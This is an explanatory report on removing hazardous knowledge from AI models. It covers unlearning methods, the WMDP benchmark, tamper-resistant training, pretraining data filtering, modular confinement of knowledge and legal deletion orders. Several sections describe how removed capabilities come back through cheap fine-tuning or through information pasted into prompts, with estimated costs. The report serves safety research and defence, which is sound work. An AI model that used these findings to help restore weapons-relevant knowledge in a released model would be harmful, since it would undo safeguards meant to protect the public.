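A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a finished model can try to remove it from the weights by unlearning. This is most useful before release, because the altered version does not replace copies people have already downloaded. Even then, anyone with the weights can train them further, and researchers have repeatedly found that a little more training restores much of the lost knowledge.

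### Data, knowledge and outputs

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for three aims that call for different methods.

| Aim | What counts as success | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of data | The model matches one trained without those data | It produces the same information from other data |
| Remove knowledge | The model matches one trained without any material on the subject | It pieces the answer together from related knowledge |
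| Suppress outputs | The model stops giving certain answers | Someone extracts the information, which is still in the weights |

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' records, and a patient named Ana asks the hospital to erase hers. Retraining the model without her records removes their influence completely. But if a user enters Ana's age and address, the model may still infer her state of health because it has learned from many similar patients. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and gives a real example. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. The model can still draw him because its training data included people's own photographs of the character.

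Suppression has the opposite weakness. The model stops giving the answers but may still contain the information. According to Bogen and colleagues, most unlearning methods for generative AI work by suppression. They are similar to delisting a web page from search results. Suppression may be enough for a company that controls access to its model, but someone who has downloaded the weights can search them for any remaining information.

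Researchers disagree about the terms. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, want to use "untraining" for removing particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. *Position* (2026) proposes nearly the reverse, reserving "machine unlearning" for deleting precisely specified data. Until researchers agree, a developer that says its model has "unlearned" bioweapons could mean any of the three aims.

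### Exact unlearning

The strictest standard for unlearning applies to the influence of data. Training on the same data can produce different weights each time because software feeds in the data in random order. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares distributions of models. Unlearning Ana's record is exact if training on all the data and then unlearning her record produces the same distribution of models as training without it.

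Retraining from scratch meets this standard but costs about as much as the original training. Bourtoule and colleagues devised a cheaper way, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). With a million records, it could work like this:

1. The developer divides the records into 20 shards of 50,000, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the records in 50 slices of 1,000 and saving the weights before each new slice.
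3. To answer a question, the 20 models vote.
4. If Ana's record is in slice 30 of shard 7, the developer deletes it, reloads the weights saved before slice 30 and retrains that one model from there. The other 19 models never used her record.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested this arrangement of 20 shards and 50 slices. Retraining was 4.63 times faster than starting from scratch for 8 requests on a set of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, retraining was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points. Sharding helps only while there are fewer than three requests per shard, which means fewer than 60 in total with 20 shards.

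SISA is a poor fit for large language models. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer has to organise training around SISA from the start, so it cannot be applied to an existing model, and that such methods are very expensive at this scale.

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) instead recorded every detail of a training run and replayed the run without the deleted examples. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the replay matched a separate check run in every weight. But it saved almost no time. With a random 5% of the examples deleted, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

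A replay has to begin before the first deleted example, so if *m* deleted examples are scattered at random, the developer must repeat on average about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run. That is half the run for one example, 95% for 20 and 99.5% for 200. A developer removing hazardous material scattered through a training set would therefore have to repeat nearly the whole run.

### Approximate methods

A developer that cannot afford this may settle for a model that is merely close to a retrained one. Triantafillou and colleagues give a standard definition of "close". For every set *R* of possible models,

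Pr[retrained model in *R*] ≤ *e*<sup>*ε*</sup> × Pr[unlearned model in *R*] + *δ*,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If *ε* and *δ* are both 0, unlearning is exact. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0, neither probability can exceed the other by more than about 10.5%. Checking this directly would take many retrained models, which is the expense the developer wanted to avoid. The usual methods for language models come with no such guarantee, and researchers judge them by how the model behaves afterwards.

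**Gradient ascent** makes the model worse at predicting the passages to be forgotten. It calculates *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w* on those passages and adds it to each weight, whereas ordinary training subtracts it. The method has no built-in stopping point, because the error on a word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word, and this grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

Gradient ascent tends to damage unrelated abilities because they depend on the same weights. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedies. Developers add a term to the training objective that preserves accuracy on other text or penalises drift from the original model's answers, or they change only the weights most closely related to the target.

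**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only worse answers, namely the material to forget. Let *r* be the probability of such an answer now, divided by its probability in the original model. NPO minimises

(2/*β*) · log(1 + *r*<sup>*β*</sup>),

where *β* is a setting the developer chooses. Compared with gradient ascent, each push on the weights has a strength of 2*r*<sup>*β*</sup>/(1 + *r*<sup>*β*</sup>). With *β* = 1, the strength is 1 at the start, 0.2 once the answer has become nine times less likely, and 0.02 once it is 99 times less likely. The forgetting slows down by itself, before it wrecks the rest of the model.

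*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning methods on a test of forgetting news articles, using the average score across six criteria. Gradient ascent scored 0.561 or 0.590, depending on the protective term used with it. NPO did modestly better with the same terms, scoring 0.625 or 0.635.

**Representation misdirection** (RMU) comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) and works on the middle of the network. As a model processes a passage, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model to turn hazardous passages into meaningless representations while leaving those of harmless passages as they were. Its loss has two terms:

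*L* = *L*<sub>forget</sub> + *α* · *L*<sub>retain</sub>

*L*<sub>forget</sub> = average of ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *c* · *u*‖²

*L*<sub>retain</sub> = average of ‖*M*<sub>new</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *M*<sub>old</sub>(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²

Here *x*<sub>f</sub> is a passage to forget and *x*<sub>r</sub> is one to retain. *M*<sub>old</sub> and *M*<sub>new</sub> are the representations at a chosen layer before and after the change, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far to push in that direction. The double bars denote distance, and *α* sets how heavily to penalise damage to harmless knowledge.

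An invented example with two-number representations shows the trade-off. Let the random target *c* · *u* be (0, 5) and *α* be 100.

| Change to the model | Hazardous passage | Forget loss | Harmless passage | Retain loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 25 | (2, 2) | 0 | 25 |
| Large and careless | (1, 4) | 2 | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 52 |
| Smaller and better aimed | (1, 3) | 5 | (2.1, 2) | 0.01 | 6 |

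The careless change scrambles the hazardous passage the most, but it disturbs the harmless one so much that the total is worse than with no change. Training therefore favours the third row.

RMU requires little computation and preserves general performance well. But Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of its effect comes from noise that the altered model adds when it processes hazardous text, not from losing the knowledge. If so, the model may still have the knowledge.

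### Measuring hazardous knowledge

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the usual test of whether unlearning has worked on dangerous subjects. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so blind guessing scores 25%. The first version of the paper (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The published test has 3,668.

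The questions cover knowledge that leads up to or is close to the most dangerous information, because a public test of that information would help attackers. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which supports using the public test as a stand-in.

The first version of the paper used a forerunner of RMU called CUT. It had the same two-term structure, but it pushed hazardous representations in the direction that separates a prompt about a novice from one about an expert. The results, now mainly of historical interest, were impressive for two open models of the time:

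| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% → 29.3% | 42.9% → 24.9% | 58.5% → 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% → 30.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

The models' general knowledge fell only slightly overall, but they lost more in subjects close to the unlearned material. Although they kept most of their college biology and computer science, they lost even introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need.

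Li and colleagues also used an automated search for prompts that would extract the knowledge. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They took this as a sign of resilience, although they ran the search on only one question from each of the two subjects. They presented unlearning mainly as a tool for companies that keep their weights private, and resistance to prompts is little evidence that the model would resist someone who can change the weights.

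Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. Bogen and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can reason about hazardous information that the user supplies.

An unlearning method can also change a model's open-ended answers while barely changing its multiple-choice score. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that cut a small Qwen model's compliance with open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4% but only lowered its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 49.32% to 48.01%. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few possible answers could still use it to pick the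 right one.

### How much comes back

Suppose a model scores 65% on WMDP before unlearning, 30% afterwards and 60% after someone trains it further. The further training restored 30 of the 35 percentage points that unlearning removed, or 86%. If the developer published only the fall from 65% to 30%, unlearning would seem to have removed almost all the knowledge that WMDP tests, because 30% is close to the score expected from guessing.

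The invented figures don't show why the score recovered. The knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the further training may have taught the model the same facts again. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test in 2024 to distinguish these explanations. They applied unlearning to a set of facts unrelated to one another, taught some back to the model and asked about the rest. With 100 such facts, for example, one could teach back 80 and ask about the other 20. The 80 contain no information about the 20, so if the model answers the questions about the 20 correctly, it must have kept those facts.

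Deeb and Roger tried several unlearning methods on four sets of facts, three of which the model had learned in its original training. When they taught some of the facts in these three sets back to the model, no method came close to halving its accuracy on the rest. They concluded that the methods were closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that a good deal of information may stay in the weights after unlearning.

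The fourth set, made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning, gave a different result. They first reported recovering these too, but after correcting an error in the data, they could not. Unlearning apparently does work on some facts that a model learned late. TOFU, a common benchmark, teaches a model about fictitious authors and then has it forget them. A method that does well on TOFU may therefore do much worse on knowledge from the original training, which is where a dangerous capability is likely to come from.

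Later work has not overturned the main finding. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the leading unlearning methods have consistently failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. Barez and colleagues add that even fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated text can bring hazardous knowledge back. A user who adapts a model for office work could therefore accidentally undo the unlearning.

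### Training a model to resist tampering

If further training is the threat, a developer can rehearse it. That is the idea behind TAR, a method of tamper-resistant training that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack on a temporary copy of the model, measures how much hazardous knowledge the copy has regained, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the training minimises

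*L*<sub>retain</sub>(*w*) + *λ* · average over simulated attacks of *L*<sub>resist</sub>(*w* after the attack).

The first term protects harmless abilities, as in RMU. The second is high when an attack succeeds, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Unlike RMU's loss, which depends only on the weights as released, TAR's also depends on what those weights would become after an attacker modified them.

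The weakness of training against simulated attacks is that a developer can simulate only some of the ways to alter a model. Casper and colleagues note that methods of this type have each trained against a narrow class of attacks. A model can resist the attacks used in its training and still fail against others. Simulating attacks also takes a lot of computing, and Barez and colleagues report that it seriously reduces stability and performance on harmless tasks.

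Developers of such defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues, drawing on studies by Qi and colleagues from 2024 and Che and colleagues from 2025, among others, report that the best defences held for only several hundred training steps when other teams tested them. The gap is smaller than it looks because one step can include many examples. If each step uses 16, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples. The outside tests still found the defences weaker than advertised, and models with longer-lasting defences tended to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

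Defences are hard to compare because studies use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering.

Several methods from 2026 have acknowledged limits. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) does not resist full fine-tuning, but the developer can restore much of the unlearning by applying the same change again afterwards. This is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but not against an attacker with a private copy, who has no reason to reapply the change.

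*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method designed to withstand further training, but warns against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety. Its experiments do not cover adversarial prompts or quantisation, which compresses a model so that people can run it at home. Earlier research had linked quantisation to the return of unlearned knowledge, so its omission is an important gap for models that mostly circulate in compressed form.

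In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, during training rather than afterward. They removed medical text from the training data and interrupted ordinary training with rounds of gradient ascent. Bringing the resulting one-billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. The result is promising for future models, but the method doesn't help with a model that has already been trained.

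Distillation may offer a compromise. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed applying unlearning to a model and then training a new model on the first one's answers. The new model's weights have never contained the hazardous knowledge, so they should have less of it hidden in them, but the developer has to pay for a second round of training.

### Why an ability is harder to remove than a record

A capability is hard to remove partly because many training examples can teach it. Triantafillou and colleagues measure how far a model depends on one example by taking the probability that it gets the example right if the example was in the training data and subtracting the probability if it was not. Suppose a model completes Ana's telephone number correctly in 90% of training runs that include her record and 1% of those that do not. The score is 0.89, and removing her record removes nearly all of the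 model's ability to complete her number. But if 1,000 articles describe a laboratory technique, the model explains it correctly with or without any one of them, so each article scores about 0 and deleting just one achieves nothing.

To remove the technique, a developer would have to find all 1,000 articles, or use a few as samples and hope that the effect spreads to the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues define the goal as a model that matches one trained without any example of the behaviour. They concede that listing every example may be impossible in practice.

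Even a complete list might not be enough, because a model can derive dangerous answers from harmless material. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to work out the formulas of toxic molecules. A developer could prevent this by removing high school chemistry, but few people would want the resulting model. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a model may reconstruct a cyberattack from basic programming concepts. They add that after losing one route to a harmful substance, a model might find another that is harder to detect.

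Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning because a person's data are specific and identifiable, whereas an ability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together. Their argument is strongest for broad skills such as programming and reasoning. It is weaker for specialised facts that a model could hardly guess, such as the details of an unusual laboratory procedure. Removing those could still deprive an attacker of important information.

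Users can also supply information that the developer removed from the weights. If someone pastes a scientific paper into a prompt, the model can reason about its contents. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks only for help with the steps that are hard to follow. Each answer might be harmless by itself, and no change to the weights can control what people do with the answers.

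Removing more knowledge also has drawbacks. Security staff and attackers use the same information about software flaws. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without this information may fail to notice dangerous flaws in code, so removing it for safety could make the model less safe in another respect. Li and colleagues suggested giving the public an altered model and approved researchers the full one. This is impossible with an open-weight release, because everyone gets the same file.

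### What a higher cost can buy

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. They think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. This is sensible because many people who would ask a model a dangerous question would not gather data and retrain it first. A sturdier safeguard would also withstand more of the ordinary fine-tuning that now removes safeguards by accident.

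The burden on an attacker is small so far. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a better defence multiplied a cost of $30 by 20, an attacker would have to spend $600, which might put off a curious teenager but not a determined group. The attacker also has to pay only once. If one person uploads the result and 599 others download it, the cost averages $1 each.

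However, money and computing time may be the wrong measures of how hard it is to restore an unlearned capability. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the need to find suitable training data is a serious obstacle, and the answer depends on whether unlearning removed the knowledge from the weights or only hid it. If the knowledge is only hidden, an attacker can retrain the model on a few facts and recover the others, as Deeb and Roger did. But an attacker has to find nearly all of the knowledge elsewhere if it was removed, and someone who can do that needs the model much less.

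## Keeping hazardous material out of training

Data filtering removes hazardous text before a model trains on it, much as off-chain storage keeps Ana's name off the ledger. Filtered models have withstood far larger amounts of hostile fine-tuning than models altered after training. But filtering cannot remove what an existing model has already learned, and users can still give a filtered model the missing information.

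### How a filter works

A training set may contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check each one carefully. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, therefore used a cheap check for everything and a better one for doubtful cases:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist. Theirs had 6,178 terms, which a language model had picked out of research papers on subjects related to biological threats.
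2. If a document contains at least two of the terms, a small language model trained as a classifier reads it and estimates how likely it is to be hazardous. About 92% of documents never reach this stage.
3. The developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold and replaces them, so that the amount of training text stays the same.
4. The developer trains the model from scratch on what is left.

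Building and running this filter took 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

The blocklist alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. If it performed equally well on a collection of a million documents that included 10,000 hazardous ones, it would catch 9,800 of them but also flag about 12,500 documents that were not hazardous.

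| Filter | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | 200 | 12,500 |
| Blocklist and a strict classifier | 500 | 5,000 |
| Blocklist and a lenient classifier | 3,000 | 500 |

A filter can err by leaving in hazardous documents, which may teach the model something the developer wanted to keep from it, or by removing harmless ones, which may deprive it of useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of mistakes by deliberately mislabelling some of their data. When the labels were good to begin with, even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing anything doubtful, because a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text, though it still loses some general ability.

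### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, a "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that contained more science. A "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%.

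The researchers tested hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on these questions, so they dropped the ones that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a separate test, they scored the four options one at a time and checked which one the model rated most probable. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

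| Model | Hazardous knowledge, multiple choice | Hazardous knowledge, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

On the multiple-choice questions, the weak filter halved the model's lead over guessing, from 18 percentage points to 9. On the other test, both filters brought the model's score close to guessing. The weak filter's better general average gives little support for filtering, because nearly all of the gain came from one test of predicting the last word of a passage.

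O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that developers add after training. Circuit breaking teaches a model to process hazardous text in a way unrelated to how it did before. The two approaches did about equally well until someone changed the weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training could resist.

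That is a large improvement, but the attack was cheap. Four such fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 8.5 chip-hours each. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) rounds this up to 10 chip-hours and estimates a cost of $50 per run.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They think the need for good training data may be a bigger obstacle, because collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They avoided this expense in their own attack by using an existing collection of 24,453 papers. An attacker who wanted truly dangerous material might not find one ready-made, but nobody has measured how much that would slow them down.

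### Supplying the missing information

Filtering, like unlearning, cannot stop a model from using hazardous information that a user pastes into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

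O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the information may not need the model. This is a good answer when the attacker wants a single, easily found fact. It is weaker when the attacker has a stack of papers and needs help understanding them. A test with one abstract per question does not measure that kind of help.

They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. One possible reason is that even false biology texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

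### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude, because an otherwise harmless document can contain a hazardous passage. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. A filter that removed only French pages would have missed those sentences, while one that removed every page containing any French would have discarded a lot of English.

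Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge such as biology. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. One version of the method replaces each medical token with a placeholder and doesn't train the model to predict the placeholder.

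The largest model trained this way, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Filtered models could still produce medical words but seldom used them correctly, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

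A model that gives nonsensical answers about medicine can be dangerous too, so a developer would want it to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford found that refusal was easier to teach after token filtering. After the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

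### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach lets the model learn from the hazardous text but directs what it learns into weights that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of each layer for this purpose. Which weights training changes depends on how the text is labelled:

| Label on the text | Reserved weights while the model reads it | Weights that training changes |
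|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Switched on | Reserved weights only |
| Harmless | Switched off | All other weights |
| Uncertain | Switched on | All weights |

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model can still handle ordinary subjects because it was trained on harmless text without using those weights.

The method works well even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter using the same labels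 would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after the unlearning method RMU. Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology made biology equally slow to restore, but left the model with less knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. Confinement made training on general knowledge about 5 to 6% less efficient. The Wikipedia model had only 254 million weights, so the experiment mainly shows that the idea can work.

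In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. They added a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 combinations.

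With half of the labels missing, the 800-million-weight model's ability to predict text on the removed subjects matched that of an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training. With ordinary filtering, the figure was 85%. A lower figure means better removal, but even perfect removal would not bring it to zero, because general language skills help a model predict specialist text.

The developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing the model's weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved researchers, without paying for a second training run. Some Anthropic researchers worked on the method, but the company has not used it in any Claude model or tested it on a model as large as the leading ones.

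### Models of proteins and genomes

Specialised biological models are a harder case for filtering. They learn patterns in proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text, and their developers usually publish the weights. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the genome model's training data. ESM3-open's developers left many viral proteins out of their protein model's data. In earlier work, researchers improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by training it on the missing data. But without an unfiltered version for comparison, they could not tell how much of the filter's effect they had undone.

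Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral data. Leaving out the viral data made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the excluded data restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

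The estimate leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Their availability removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow an attacker. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data on a virus family to predict its proteins well, and learned little about it from other families. They suggest restricting access to the most sensitive data, which would be more useful for future discoveries than for sequences that people have already copied. Their tests measured prediction, and they do not know to what extent better predictions would help someone cause harm.

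### Larger models and commercial use

The 2026 experiments on language models used models no larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were about 1/400 the size of the largest open models released that year. The evidence about larger models therefore comes from trends among small ones.

Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering put larger models further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Glarou and Jaggi saw a similar trend with active suppression, which had a twentyfold advantage over filtering alone but only a threefold advantage in their smallest model. Even so, an attacker needed only 2.09 million tokens to recover the lost performance in the largest model. That test measured how well the model predicted medical text, which may recover sooner than its ability to answer questions.

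In the experiments on proteins, filtered models improved with size, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap between them grew. On one test of viral proteins, a filtered model gained about 36% as much from the increase in size as an unfiltered one. If that continues, a very large filtered model could be more capable in the hazardous subject than a small unfiltered one.

Many developers already filter their training data. OpenAI says in its gpt-oss documentation that it "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially for dangerous biological knowledge (Fortune, 2025). Maiwald and colleagues also cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as models trained on filtered data. But O'Brien and colleagues found that the developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, who worked on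 *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company's filter works as well as the one tested in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third, while its useful abilities survived. This reduction was worthwhile, but a filter that leaves two-thirds of the margin cannot be a developer's only safeguard.

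### What counts as hazardous

The blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues can catch a lot of useful science because it includes terms such as "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". An article about a coronavirus vaccine could easily contain two of these terms, in which case the strong filter would delete it. The classifier is meant to keep such articles, but someone still has to choose its criteria.

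O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP's existing choice of subjects as their target and left open what a developer should exclude for a real product. The knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps with that needed to make a biological weapon, as Roland and colleagues observe, so even experts who agree on the facts may disagree about what to remove. A developer who releases a model's weights openly has to make one choice for all users.

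Even a classifier that identifies a subject perfectly might remove the wrong text. Rathi and Radford note that filters target text about a hazardous subject, whereas developers want to remove text that improves a hazardous ability. The two only partly overlap. A general guide to solving laboratory problems might help an attacker more than a history of biological weapons, though only the history mentions weapons.

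Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and other harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs few precise facts to be abusive or to try to help with a harmful request. A model does need precise facts to explain an unusual laboratory procedure, and those facts may appear in only a small share of its training documents.

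Mistakes in choosing which subjects to filter out take a lot of computing to fix. If a developer discovers a new hazard after training, it has to filter the data again and retrain the model, or fall back on unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days on 128 chips to train each of their fairly small models.

### Whether a model can work out what is missing

Filtering, like unlearning, may fail if a model can derive dangerous answers from harmless material. Rathi and Radford suggest, but have not tested, that filtering might become more effective as models grow and then less effective beyond a certain size. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that get past the filter or that the model finds with a search tool.

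They argue that filtering would still help because the model would have to reason at length about the hazardous subject, which would give a monitoring system more chances to detect it. This extra chance of detection helps only a company that runs the model on its own servers.

Kyle O'Brien, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, argues in a forum post that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will not hold up as models improve. He wants developers to find ways to stop open models from reasoning about dangerous information even when a user supplies it.

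The existing experiments used small models that were not trained to reason through long problems, so they can't settle whether leading models can fill gaps in their training. Leading models were proving major mathematical conjectures by late 2026, so it would be unwise to assume that they can't. As with unlearning, models are probably better at rebuilding broad skills such as programming than specialised laboratory details, so filtering is likely to stay effective for longer in laboratory biology than in cyberattacks.

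## Legal powers to have an AI model deleted or recalled

Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy AI models they had trained on unlawfully obtained data. The companies held those models themselves, so they could delete them. The EU has a newer and broader power to make a developer withdraw or recall a model already on the market. Both kinds of order bind the developer but do not directly bind other people who have downloaded the weights.

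### Destroying models that a company still holds

The first order concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) recounts that the FTC accused the company of collecting Facebook users' personal information by deception and using it to train algorithms that targeted advertisements. The company had to delete the information and any algorithm that originated from it "in whole or in part".

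The FTC targeted the algorithms because a model stays useful after its developer deletes the training data. Earlier in 2019, it had fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent, but let the company keep the algorithms trained on those data. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine would not reverse the value that YouTube's prediction algorithm had gained.

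The 2021 settlement with Everalbum shows how such an order works. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos, and trained face recognition software on its users' pictures. According to the FTC, it switched on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, although it had promised to delete them. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deadlines:

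| What Everalbum had to delete | Deadline | Effect of a user's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts | 30 days | None |
| Face embeddings, the numerical descriptions of faces that software calculates from photos | 90 days | Everalbum could keep the embedding |
| Any model developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users | 90 days | None |

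Everalbum could keep an embedding, which describes one face, if the user consented, but consent did not allow it to keep a model it had trained on many people's faces. Otherwise, it could keep an item only if another legal duty required it to, for example as evidence in a lawsuit.

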